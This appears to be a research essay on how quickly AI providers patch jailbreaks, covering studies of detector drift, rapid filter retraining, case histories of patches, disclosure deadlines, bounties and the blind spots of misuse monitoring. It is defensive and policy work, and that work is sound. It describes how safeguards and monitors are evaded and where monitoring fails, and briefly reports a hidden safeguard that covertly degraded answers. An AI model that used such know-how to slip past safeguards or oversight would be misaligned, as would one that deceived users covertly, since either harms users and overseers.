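*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to turn this into a deadline. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. In the paper, a hypothetical developer pays testers to evade the safeguards, measures how long it takes them, and uses the result to estimate how many people would attempt serious harm and succeed. The developer then forecasts the risk for the coming month, including the worst case in which the safeguards suddenly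 stop working. If the risk would stay below the agreed limit for the whole month, the developer has a month to fix the problem.

Clymer and colleagues point out that the month is an arbitrary placeholder. They also assume that their hypothetical developer updates its models with newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, which is not evidence that any real company does so. Still, their approach is better than a universal deadline because it allows different amounts of time for a jailbreak that helps with phishing emails and one that helps with a biological weapon.

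In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for ease of finding. Staff can also raise the overall rating if no quick fix is available. The scale could underrate a jailbreak that is hard to find but that a small group already uses, unless staff choose to raise its rating.

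### A filter that goes out of date

A filter gradually becomes less effective as people change their prompts, even if nobody attacks it directly. Piet and colleagues measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months.

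The researchers then tried retraining the detector every week without new human labels, a method they call self-training. Each week's detector sorted the new prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary requests, and the researchers used those decisions as labels to train the next one. The unchanged detector missed about 4 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3 per cent, with both set to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary requests by mistake. Retraining with human labels for every prompt gave the same result as self-training.

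This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each detector could recognise most of the following week's. Monthly retraining worked just as well in the final month of data. But a detector that trains on its own labels can repeat its mistakes, so it needed a good start. When the researchers labelled only the first week of data and allowed 1 per cent false alarms, weekly self-training caught slightly fewer jailbreaks than no retraining (97.5 per cent, against 98.0).

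The detector also caught few unfamiliar jailbreaks: only 10 and 14 per cent of those that produced harmful answers, for two machine-generated types absent from its training data. In the researchers' second method, when an answer seems harmful, the system tries the reusable part of the prompt with ten other forbidden requests and checks whether it produces several kinds of harm. This method caught 51 and 79 per cent of the same jailbreaks. It was less accurate on familiar ones, so the team suggests using it to alert analysts or to supplement the detector.

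The dataset probably makes the task look easier than it is for a provider today. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combine just 76 texts from one website with different harmful requests. The researchers had no records of which jailbreaks people used on a given day, so they simulated this from the site's votes. Half of the simulated users were novices who tended to choose the prompts with the most votes, and the rest were experienced users who preferred prompts that were gaining votes quickly.

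The simulation also left out the start of each jailbreak's spread, because Piet and colleagues treated the day a prompt received the most net votes as its first day. In the Bass model, a patch does the most good in the early days, so these results can't show how quickly a filter must respond to a new jailbreak.

They included only jailbreaks that work in a single message and assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. Real attackers notice when a prompt stops working and change it. Some also use methods that involve several messages or models, as Bitsight has reported more recently. The slow change in the 2023 data may therefore reflect people copying the same popular prompts, and weekly updates may be too slow for attackers who revise their methods every day.

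### Building a new filter in a day

Providers can now update a filter much faster than once a week. Peng and colleagues showed the basic method in 2024. They gave a language model one example of each type of jailbreak, had it write up to 1,000 variations, and trained a filter on these. Across three models, this reduced the success of the same types of jailbreak by 99.6 per cent and of altered versions by 93.6 per cent. When the filter was trained on the original examples alone, jailbreaks still succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent when it was trained on all the variations.

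Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack its filters. It trained a new filter on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Splitting the prompts by date makes this a more realistic test than most. But the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the new filter, so the result doesn't show how long the filter would have kept working once they started trying to get past it.

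The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells filters to other businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the company's filter since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting examples. AI models then write about 4,000 training examples in five hours and check them in three, and training the filter takes another six. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the company's earlier manual method.

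In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other after two failed attempts. Previously, staff could handle only three or four a month. However, some of these threats were new kinds of forbidden content rather than ways around a safeguard. Ming and colleagues describe six cases in detail, three of each kind.

The 16 to 24 hours also begin only after somebody has noticed the threat. Staff need at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak before the process starts. The system also searches customers' conversations for unfamiliar kinds of harmful content, but it passes a group of similar conversations to staff only once there are at least 30. A jailbreak that a few people use occasionally might never reach that number. Faster training therefore shortens the response to widespread jailbreaks much more than to private ones.

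### How quickly do providers respond?

Companies have published a few response times, mostly for flaws that government testers reported to them directly. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. These were software flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, so the response time is weak evidence of how long it takes to stop a jailbreak.

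From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. The teams met about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by training its filters further, and to others by changing the product or how it enforced its rules. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned.

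A much more public case followed in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the newly released model identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On 12 June, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

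During those 19 days the company also had to satisfy the government, so they are a poor measure of how long the patch took. The case shows that a provider can stop a jailbreak immediately by withdrawing the model, but every legitimate user then loses access too. The benefit here was apparently small, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

A patch may also fail without anyone noticing. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* describes a universal jailbreak that UK AISI's experts developed in six hours. A configuration problem then prevented the institute from verifying OpenAI's patch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters for production use, warns that errors in the surrounding software can make even a perfect filter useless. Testing the whole product after each update takes time but can reveal that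 a fix isn't working.

In its account of its GPT-5.6 safeguards, OpenAI also says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again, but it doesn't say how long these steps take. None of the published cases covers the full period from a jailbreak's first use to its patch. Companies also choose which successes to publicise, so their typical response may be slower.

### The costs of haste

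The most obvious drawback of a hurried patch is that it blocks harmless requests. After Anthropic's rapid update in the 2025 test, wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. The company thought adding more harmless biology questions to the training data would probably fix this. Its June 2026 filter for Fable 5 also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

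Small error rates matter on a large service. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless requests will block 1,000 out of every million. Some of the people affected may look for a jailbreak, which would increase the audience for the next one.

But a fast update can also reduce false refusals. Sangfor's original filter blocked 67 per cent of harmless prompts that resembled one of the new jailbreak techniques. An updated version blocked only 1.7 per cent of them and still caught nearly 98 per cent of the harmful ones. Its training examples included harmless prompts written in the same style, so it could learn that the style alone was not a sign of misuse. Results on general tests stayed about the same.

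A developer can also start with a crude filter and refine it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Over several weeks, it rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained the filter. The update in August reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent. In the meantime, people who wanted help understanding a lab result had to use the weaker model. That restriction may be reasonable when the alternative is a serious risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for a jailbreak that produces rude jokes.

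In ordinary software, a published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with public fixes and found that the fix usually appeared before the flaw's official disclosure, with a median gap of 18 days. AI companies don't normally publish their filters, so attackers learn less from a patch, but they can still see that a prompt has stopped working and try variations until one succeeds. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who understand how a provider updates its filters may also learn to exploit those updates.

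A provider could reveal less by quietly giving worse answers instead of refusing, but this would also deceive innocent users. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard of this kind against people suspected of building competing AI models. After complaints, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible, although this would mean more false alarms. It already told users when its hacking and biology filters had diverted a request.

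Automatic updates create a further risk because attackers could send misleading examples to mistrain a filter. Sangfor therefore still has a person confirm each new threat before training starts. This check is part of the two hours of staff time each update takes, and Ming and colleagues accept the delay because it makes the process harder to manipulate.

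## When should a flaw be disclosed, and to whom?

A provider can patch a jailbreak only after learning about it, and the person who finds it is often an outsider who could report it to the provider, publish it, sell it or keep it to themselves. People who find flaws in ordinary software have faced the same choice for decades. Many now follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing the details after an agreed time.

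### Why finders set deadlines

Publishing a flaw pushes the company to fix it, but also helps attackers. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that decides when to publish a flaw and a software company that decides when to release a fix. The company typically takes longer than is best for society, and the public body can speed it up by shortening how long the flaw stays secret.

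A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the company fixes the flaw after τ days and the finder publishes it after T days. The flaw does harm worth a per day while it is secret and b per day once it is public but unfixed. Faster fixes cost more, so a fix that takes τ days costs k/τ. The company bears only a fraction λ of the harm. If it misses the deadline, its total cost is:

k/τ + λ[aT + b(τ − T)]

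If it meets the deadline, its cost is k/τ + λaτ. The table uses invented values (a = 1, b = 9, k = 900, λ = ¼) and counts all of the harm, including the part that falls on other people:

| Finder publishes after | Company fixes it after | Harm | Cost of the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 20 days | 180 | 45 | 225 |
| 10 days | 20 days | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| 20 days | 20 days | 20 | 45 | 65 |
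| 30 days | 30 days | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| no deadline | 60 days | 60 | 15 | 75 |

Without a deadline, the company takes 60 days to fix the flaw because it ignores three-quarters of the harm. With a 30-day deadline, it finishes on day 30. A 10-day deadline backfires because the company still takes 20 days, and attackers can read about the flaw for the last 10.

The deadline should also be shorter for a jailbreak that a closed group already uses than for one that only its finder knows, because more people can do harm with it before publication. If that harm were 2.25 per day instead of 1, the best deadline would fall from 30 days to 20.

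Arora and his co-authors found that giving a company more time does not always produce a better fix. They also found that the deadline can be shorter when some users can protect themselves in the meantime, although this may leave the remaining users worse off.

Another model, in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, treats each software update as a disclosure, because attackers learn from it that a flaw exists. Releasing an update can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. Otherwise, the update may reveal a flaw they would not have found. If the same reasoning holds for jailbreaks, publishing one helps attackers most when the AI model is well defended, since finding another would cost thousands of dollars.

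### How long software fixes take

The deadlines that finders use are conventions. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles reports of software flaws, has long used 45 days as its default. Under a policy from 2021, Google's Project Zero gave companies 90 days, but only seven if attackers were already using the flaw.

Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, examined about 22,700 publicly recorded flaws in 9,800 software projects. The median time to a fix was 34 days, and a flaw had a 20 per cent chance of still being open after 150 days. Projects with more than a thousand contributors took a median of 68 days, more than twice as long as smaller projects. The data end in 2021–22, and the team left out flaws that took more than a year to fix, so the true delays were probably longer.

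The fixes in *PoCEvolve* seem to have come much sooner, since 97.1 per cent appeared before the flaw's official announcement. The mean gap was 147 days, far above the median of 18, so some fixes were public long before the announcement. The sample covers only flaws with a retrievable fix on one code-sharing site, about 7 per cent of all those on record.

The two studies dated fixes differently. *PoCEvolve* uses the first fix in any project, while Przymus and colleagues used the last related change in each project. Many projects reuse other people's code, so the original developers may repair a flaw before it is announced while projects that copied their code remain exposed for weeks.

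### What changes when the flaw is a jailbreak

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, especially models built on the same base. Someone who reports such a jailbreak to only one provider, waits for its patch and then publishes may leave the others exposed. The other providers are like software projects that have copied faulty code, except that they may not know they share the problem.

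One of the main reasons for keeping a software flaw secret after a fix exists is that the fix protects only the customers who install it. When a provider patches a hosted model, the patch protects its service for all users at once. If a jailbreak works on only one hosted model, its finder can therefore reasonably publish soon after a successful patch.

It can be hard to tell whether a patch has succeeded. Many of the blocked prompts of 2023 worked again once they were reworded, and software fixes can be incomplete too. Developers repaired two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. A month later, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same route of attack. Someone who finds a flaw and publishes it right after the first patch may be giving readers a starting point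 for the next attack.

Researchers usually agree to keep a flaw secret while the developer fixes it, but the developer cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A disclosure deadline can still push the developer to protect the next release.

Software flaws and jailbreaks may differ most in the skill needed to use them once they are published. Someone who reads about a software flaw often has to write an attack program and adapt it to the victim's computer. A published jailbreak may be ready to use, so a reader can try it within a minute.

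### From research papers to forums

Offenders read the research. Dupont and colleagues found a June 2025 paper about jailbreaking linked on a Russian-language forum on 9 July, at most 38 days after the paper's release. A forum member posted only the title and the link, so this is evidence that the paper reached the forum, but not that anyone there used it.

Forums can pick up a method within a few weeks of its publication, so researchers cannot assume that only colleagues will read a paper before providers act on it. If a provider first learns of a method from the paper and needs two months to build a defence, forum members may have several weeks to try it. If the researchers had told the provider two months before publication, the method would have stopped working before it reached the forum.

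But one post cannot establish a typical delay. Dupont and colleagues were studying conversations about AI and did not track a set of papers to see which reached forums. Most papers may attract no interest there. Forum members also had plenty of ready-made prompts, so a paper whose method needs specialist equipment or long computation would probably have been of little use to them.

### A leak before the fix

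The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how keeping a flaw secret can fail. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several of the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers already knew of the problem. In 2026 another security team developed working attacks with help from AI.

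An AI company could make a similar mistake by dismissing a jailbreak because its current model knows too little to do much harm, then releasing a more capable model with the same weakness. A deadline at least forces somebody to look at the report again.

Alexandre Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, gives the timeline in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026). The private report arrived on 27 August. Developers opened a proposed fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October, after changing 390 files. Several companies knew of the flaws and had agreed to an embargo, a promise to say nothing about them until a set date.

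On 20 October an anonymous post, screenshots and a short video of an attack appeared online. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws, saying "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET". PHP brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, 55 days after the report.

The software company Chainguard shipped fixes to its customers during the embargo. Its chief executive defended this by citing reports of attacks, but Eric L. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports are unconvincing. The dispute shows that any participant in an embargo can decide that an exception is justified and leave everyone else to bear the consequences.

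The leak also misled defenders. According to Daubois, it was right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details. The most widely repeated advice protected against only one of the two flaws. For the other, none of the accounts he read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's notice recommended first.

Some attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites Amazon's finding that attempts began on 17 October, three days earlier. Someone under the embargo may have told others about the flaws, or someone else may have found them independently. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts became much more common after the fix came out. By 22 October, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services were still running affected versions, and only about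 a million had the fix.

The expected mass break-ins did not happen that week. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. The security company CrowdSec counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attacks in the first five days and found no sign of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026).

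By 26 October a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers whose setup unusually favoured attackers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The article reported no known widespread exploitation as of that afternoon. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records the first successful attack on the security company's own decoys on 28 October. Whittaker's later headline described a wave of mass hacks as largely averted, but Ferreira's, on 4 November, described attacks as ravaging servers.

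Technical difficulty explains much of the delay between the leak and a successful attack. Experts told Greig that most of the attack programs in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions, because ordinary servers had a further layer of protection. Defenders usually get no such delay when a jailbreak leaks. So although the PHP leak did less damage than many people had feared, it is poor evidence that leaking a working prompt would be harmless.

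Other software flaws left defenders with far less time, and decisions about whom to tell first also affected who was protected first. In April 2026, the makers of cPanel, a program for managing websites, privately warned hosting companies about a flaw. A working attack became public about 27 hours later, according to rfxn (2026). In July, attackers were probing websites within hours of a fix for the publishing software WordPress. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) explains that the company's paying customers received extra protection the same day, while users of its free version waited 30 days.

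### Publish, delay or hold back the details

Supporters of full publication argue that secrecy mainly protects companies from embarrassment. Public evidence lets customers compare products, lets other researchers check a result, lets outsiders test whether a patch works, and helps small developers who would never receive a private warning. These are strong reasons to publish research, but most of them still hold if a working prompt is withheld until the provider has had a chance to respond.

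Delaying publication gives the provider a chance to fix the flaw before it becomes public. But the finder and the provider may disagree about when it is fixed, and a provider that controls the publication date can keep postponing it. A firm deadline solves this, as long as the finder is willing to publish something when it expires.

With partial publication, the finder describes the type of weakness, how often it worked and which models it affected, but leaves out the working text. This restores some of the difficulty that slowed attackers in the PHP case. A skilled reader may still reconstruct the method, perhaps with another AI model's help, but someone who relies on copying ready-made text cannot.

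In the simplified disclosure model, leaving out the working text makes publication safer but puts less pressure on the company to fix the flaw. Suppose the omission reduces the daily harm after publication from 9 to 2. The total loss from immediate publication then falls from 225 to about 106. But the company also has less to fear from the deadline, so the fastest fix the finder can force takes about 42 days instead of 20. Bad publicity, customers or regulators could make up for the lost pressure.

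### Reporting to several companies safely

Outside researchers need somewhere to send a report and some assurance that the company won't punish them for it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues propose three changes. Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and include legal safe harbours, which are promises not to take action against good-faith researchers. Shared infrastructure would then pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

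A promise not to sue does not protect a researcher's account. A researcher who tests a jailbreak sends the same forbidden requests as an offender, so the provider's systems may ban the account before the work is finished. In an earlier proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others therefore also asked companies to protect good-faith researchers from suspension.

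Protection for researchers needs limits, or an offender could claim to be doing research whenever a filter catches a request. It would be reasonable to require researchers to register beforehand, involve no real victims and promptly report what they find. Registration would exclude some hobbyists who prefer to stay anonymous, so companies should also accept anonymous reports, even if they cannot promise those people as much protection.

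Sharing between companies matters because someone who finds a jailbreak often cannot tell which models it affects, and testing it on several services may break each one's rules. A central body could run each reported jailbreak on many models and alert the affected providers on the same day. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. That helps its members, but not smaller companies outside the group.

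Dupont and colleagues go further and want governments to encourage or compel leading AI companies to monitor misuse and share what they learn, including with competitors. Compulsion may be necessary when a company fears that rivals will use its reports in their advertising. But voluntary sharing is quicker to arrange, and a badly written law could produce thousands of trivial reports.

Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 95 per cent with five recipients and about 61 per cent with 50. A coordinating body could limit this risk by sending the working text only to providers whose models fail its tests. Other companies could receive a description and a contact for questions.

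### Do bounties draw finders away from forums?

Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use one to get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry test questions. OpenAI chose the participants from applicants, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Forum members know about such offers. Dupont and colleagues quote a May 2025 exchange in which someone asked to buy a jailbreak for Claude, and another member replied that it would be difficult because the developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000. The member was not sure what the offer covered, but the exchange suggests that bounties can influence what people expect a jailbreak to cost. A buyer with a small budget has little to offer someone who could claim the bounty instead.

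No study seems to have measured how many people who find a flaw report it for a bounty instead of posting it on a forum. Professional red-teamers would probably have reported their findings without a bounty. Offenders may not want to identify themselves to claim the money, and hobbyists who enjoy the attention may prefer to post a screenshot. The large prizes of 2025 were also for jailbreaks related to weapons, so someone with a way to produce sexual images or fraudulent messages may have had nothing to claim.

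The rewards can also be small for the work involved. Someone who expected to spend $14,000, FAR.AI's minimum estimate for the strongest models, would need about a 54 per cent chance of winning a $26,000 prize to break even. A company could attract more people by paying for partial results and for jailbreaks that already circulate privately.

Bounties may do more to break up closed groups than to recruit the original finders. If 30 people share a secret jailbreak, any of them can report it and collect the whole prize. For every member to value the jailbreak more than a $26,000 prize, it would have to be worth more than $780,000 to the group as a whole. Loyalty and fear of exposure make betrayal less likely, but a seller still has to worry that any new customer will report the jailbreak. A provider can increase that worry by paying people who report a jailbreak they did not invent.

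### Matching the rule to the spread

No single deadline suits every evasion technique. The most sensible default is a private report to all affected providers, followed by publication on a fixed date without the working text. The timing should change with the way the technique is already spreading:

| Situation | Whom to tell first | When and what to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finder knows a jailbreak for one hosted model | that provider | a description after the patch, or after about a month if there is none |
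| Only the finder knows a jailbreak that works on several hosted models | all affected providers on the same day | a description on one shared date |
| A closed group is using a jailbreak | all affected providers at once | a warning within days, details later |
| A jailbreak is already public | all affected providers at once | a warning immediately, without repeating the text |
| A recipe removes an open-weight model's safeguards | developers and hosting sites | the size of the risk, but not the recipe |

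The one-month period is a judgement based on how quickly providers can act. Anthropic can often adjust a filter within ten days, so 90 days would be generous for an ordinary jailbreak. A weakness that requires a new kind of defence may justify an extension if the company explains what it is doing and limits access to the affected feature in the meantime.

An embargo makes little sense for a jailbreak that strangers are already passing around, because it would mainly hide the jailbreak from other providers and from researchers who could help. If only a closed group has the jailbreak, its members may notice even an early warning and switch to another method, so the provider should have a few days to find the accounts involved before anyone publishes.

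The case for withholding details indefinitely is strongest for recipes that alter open-weight models, because developers cannot patch existing copies and a working recipe can be reused on the next model. Researchers can still publish how much time and computing power the alteration took, which developers need to know before deciding whether to release another model.

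## What can monitoring see, and what does it miss?

Deciding when to disclose a jailbreak requires finding out who already has it. Researchers and security companies collect posts from forums and chat channels, while AI providers examine how customers use their models. Forum posts show that people are discussing a technique, but seldom that it works. Providers can see a technique working but may not know where the user got it.

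### Collecting posts

In November 2025, Flare was collecting roughly 150,000 posts a day from forums and markets, too many for any analyst to read. Dupont and colleagues explain that analysts instead type a question in ordinary language, and a language model retrieves threads that seem relevant. Analysts can narrow the search by date, forum or the poster's apparent skill. Other tools summarise each thread in about six sentences and translate it.

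Everything after the first search depends on what that search finds. Dupont and colleagues cite an evaluation that gave Flare's system an accuracy of 96 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent, meaning that nine in ten of the items it picked out were correct. Neither figure shows how many relevant threads a search misses. Suppose that 100 threads out of 10,000 are relevant. A system could find only 45 of them, wrongly select five irrelevant threads, and still score 90 per cent for precision and over 99 per cent for accuracy.

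The size of the collection they searched is also unclear. Dupont and colleagues report starting with 692,333 posts, which Flare would have gathered in under five days at its November rate. The number may not include all the posts from those seven months, so it is a poor basis for estimating what share of forum discussion concerns AI.

Hughes and colleagues used a statistical model that groups threads by topic without researchers having to specify what to look for. When they checked it on six boards devoted to AI, 43.7 per cent of the threads did not fit any topic. A topic needed at least ten threads, so the model would have left a new technique that appeared in only three ungrouped, just when a warning would be most useful. A system built to look for jailbreaks, such as PrompTrend, avoids some of this problem, but only on the platforms its makers chose.

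### Asking instead of waiting

Forum members often leave out the details an analyst wants. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) describes DarkBot, a program that joins conversations under a false identity and asks for those details. It divides the work among eleven language-model agents. Some decide whether a thread is relevant and permitted, others choose what to ask, and the rest write the question in the forum's slang and check it. DarkBot ends the conversation if someone accuses it of being a bot or tries to jailbreak it.

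The team first tested DarkBot on 100 old threads from CrimeBB. It was given only the opening post of each thread and had to ask questions to learn more. Another language model played the other members, supplying an original reply whenever a question asked for what that reply contained. The opening posts included 32.3 per cent of the hacking techniques in the full threads, and DarkBot's questions raised this to 72.8 per cent. A single-agent version reached 51.4 per cent. DarkBot asked 928 questions to uncover 159 new techniques, or about six per technique. The simulated members could not lie or ignore a question, as real members can.

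For a more realistic test, the researchers published each of 20 opening posts on two forums and let DarkBot join one of the two threads. After a week, the threads with DarkBot contained 223 pieces of useful information about threats, and the others contained 154. Bossi and colleagues report an average difference of 3.85 per pair, although their totals give 3.45. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.37 to 7.38, so the benefit could be very small. Other people posted a similar number of messages in both sets of threads (90 and 84), which suggests that DarkBot led them to give more detail rather than to post more.

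DarkBot then took part in 104 conversations that other people had started. On an open forum about online marketing, 22 of 33 threads produced a relevant reply, compared with 16 of 57 on Dread. One person described the contents of a stolen database and confirmed still having access to it. Another was already testing an attack method that had been public for only a month. No forum suspended DarkBot's accounts, and nobody openly accused it of being automated.

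Some forum members would continue talking only in private, where the team's ethical rules prevented DarkBot from following. The rules also excluded forums that required payment, an invitation or proof of affiliation. DarkBot can therefore collect more information from open forums, but it does not reach the closed groups that ordinary collection misses. The study covered hacking in general, and people may be less willing to explain a working jailbreak, since telling a stranger could get it patched.

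### What providers detect

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company relies on partner organisations and public sources, as well as its own automated detection and enforcement staff, to find suspicious activity. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where possible, who they are, and the company bans the accounts.

Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related breaches between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised AI systems to work on an attack, and no longer in technical skill. Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect this kind of organisation.

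Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. Anthropic shared information with authorities and other companies when it thought this was appropriate. The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report does not show what typical misuse looks like.

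One case gives some idea of the delays. People whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI API keys during several break-ins and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic may have taken more or less time than that to notice the misuse. Even so, three weeks is a long time for such a group. In another of its break-ins, only hours passed between first access and bulk data theft.

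The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover two scams, one operation to target individuals and four covert influence campaigns. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces the report, offenders usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models for different steps. A ban by one provider may therefore interrupt only part of an operation, and the provider may not recognise that part as harmful without seeing the rest.

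Google can compare more kinds of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the use of Google's Gemini model and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In May, Google announced that it had found a program for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believed someone had developed the program with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

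In February, Google (2026) reported disabling accounts and strengthening Gemini against misuse. The seller of Xanthorox, a dark AI service, claimed to have built a private model. *Google*, a Security Affairs article about Google's findings, reports that the service ran on a combination of commercial and open-source AI tools, which someone who saw only the advertisement could not have known.

To judge how quickly the companies respond, outsiders would need the dates of the first misuse, the first alert and the ban for every case, including unpublished ones. They would still know nothing about misuse that nobody detected. This gap matters especially for jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets past a filter may also get past a monitoring system that relies on similar classifiers.

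### Blind spots

| | Forum and chat collection | Provider monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Private groups | missed unless a member leaks posts or an analyst gets in | can see members who use the provider's model |
| Downloaded models | can see people discussing or sharing them | cannot see their use |
| Several companies' models | seen only if someone describes using them | each company sees its own part |
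| Slang and other languages | searches and translations may miss the meaning | a model may understand a request that the detector misses |
| False identities | analysts look like offenders | testers look like offenders, and thieves look like customers |

Language limits monitoring more than people might expect, given the translation tools available. Ricaldi and colleagues kept only English pages in their six-year study of the dark web and removed any page captured four times or fewer. After these and other filters, about 7.4 million of 11.3 million page copies remained. The filters may be reasonable for studying long-term trends, but they exclude discussions in Russian and pages that quickly disappear. Hughes and colleagues searched for English terms and the names of AI products, so they could miss a thread that used only a nickname or a foreign word.

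Machine-written posts are harder to filter out. Hughes and colleagues found members using chatbots to write long explanations of basic subjects, apparently to build a reputation. Some forum owners had even added chatbots to revive interest. AI-writing detectors would not solve this. When Bossi and colleagues tried one, messages on the marketing forum from DarkBot, an entirely automated account, received an average AI score of 6.9 per cent, while other users' posts scored 27.6 per cent. Some of those users may have been using AI themselves, but the detector still failed to identify DarkBot.

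Active monitoring makes this problem worse. DarkBot published 213 messages in its live conversations, and the researchers wrote the opening posts for 40 more threads. A later study could easily include all of these as messages from offenders. If several companies and police forces used similar programs, the programs could question one another.

### Better signs than mentions

Hughes and colleagues suggest judging safeguards by the prices of AI-made sexualised images, as an alternative to counting mentions. They did not measure how these prices changed, but they quote an advertisement from the second quarter of 2023 that shows how the method might work. The seller charged $1 for one picture, $8 for 10, $40 for 50 and $75 for 90.

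The price per picture fell from $1 to 80 cents as packages got larger, then rose to 83 cents for the largest package. A useful price index would have to compare packages of the same size from many sellers over time. Researchers could test it against early 2026, when people could make such pictures with Grok. If prices respond to safeguards, they should have fallen then.

Prices for stolen accounts are harder to interpret. If a provider starts closing stolen accounts sooner, buyers will pay less for each one, even though the safeguard has improved. The cost per day of working access would be a better measure. In an invented example, an $80 account that lasts 20 days costs $4 a day, while a $40 account that lasts five days costs $8 a day.

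Another possible indicator is the time between the first sighting of a technique and its appearance in a product for sale. If that gap shrank, sellers would be turning techniques into services faster, and providers would have less time to respond. There seems to be no systematic data on this. Trim announced the automated tool 100 days after publishing the free tutorial on Claude, but one case cannot establish a normal delay. Hughes and colleagues found that threads about reselling OpenAI credit increased a few months after ChatGPT's release, but this reflects interest in a new product rather than the spread of a particular technique.

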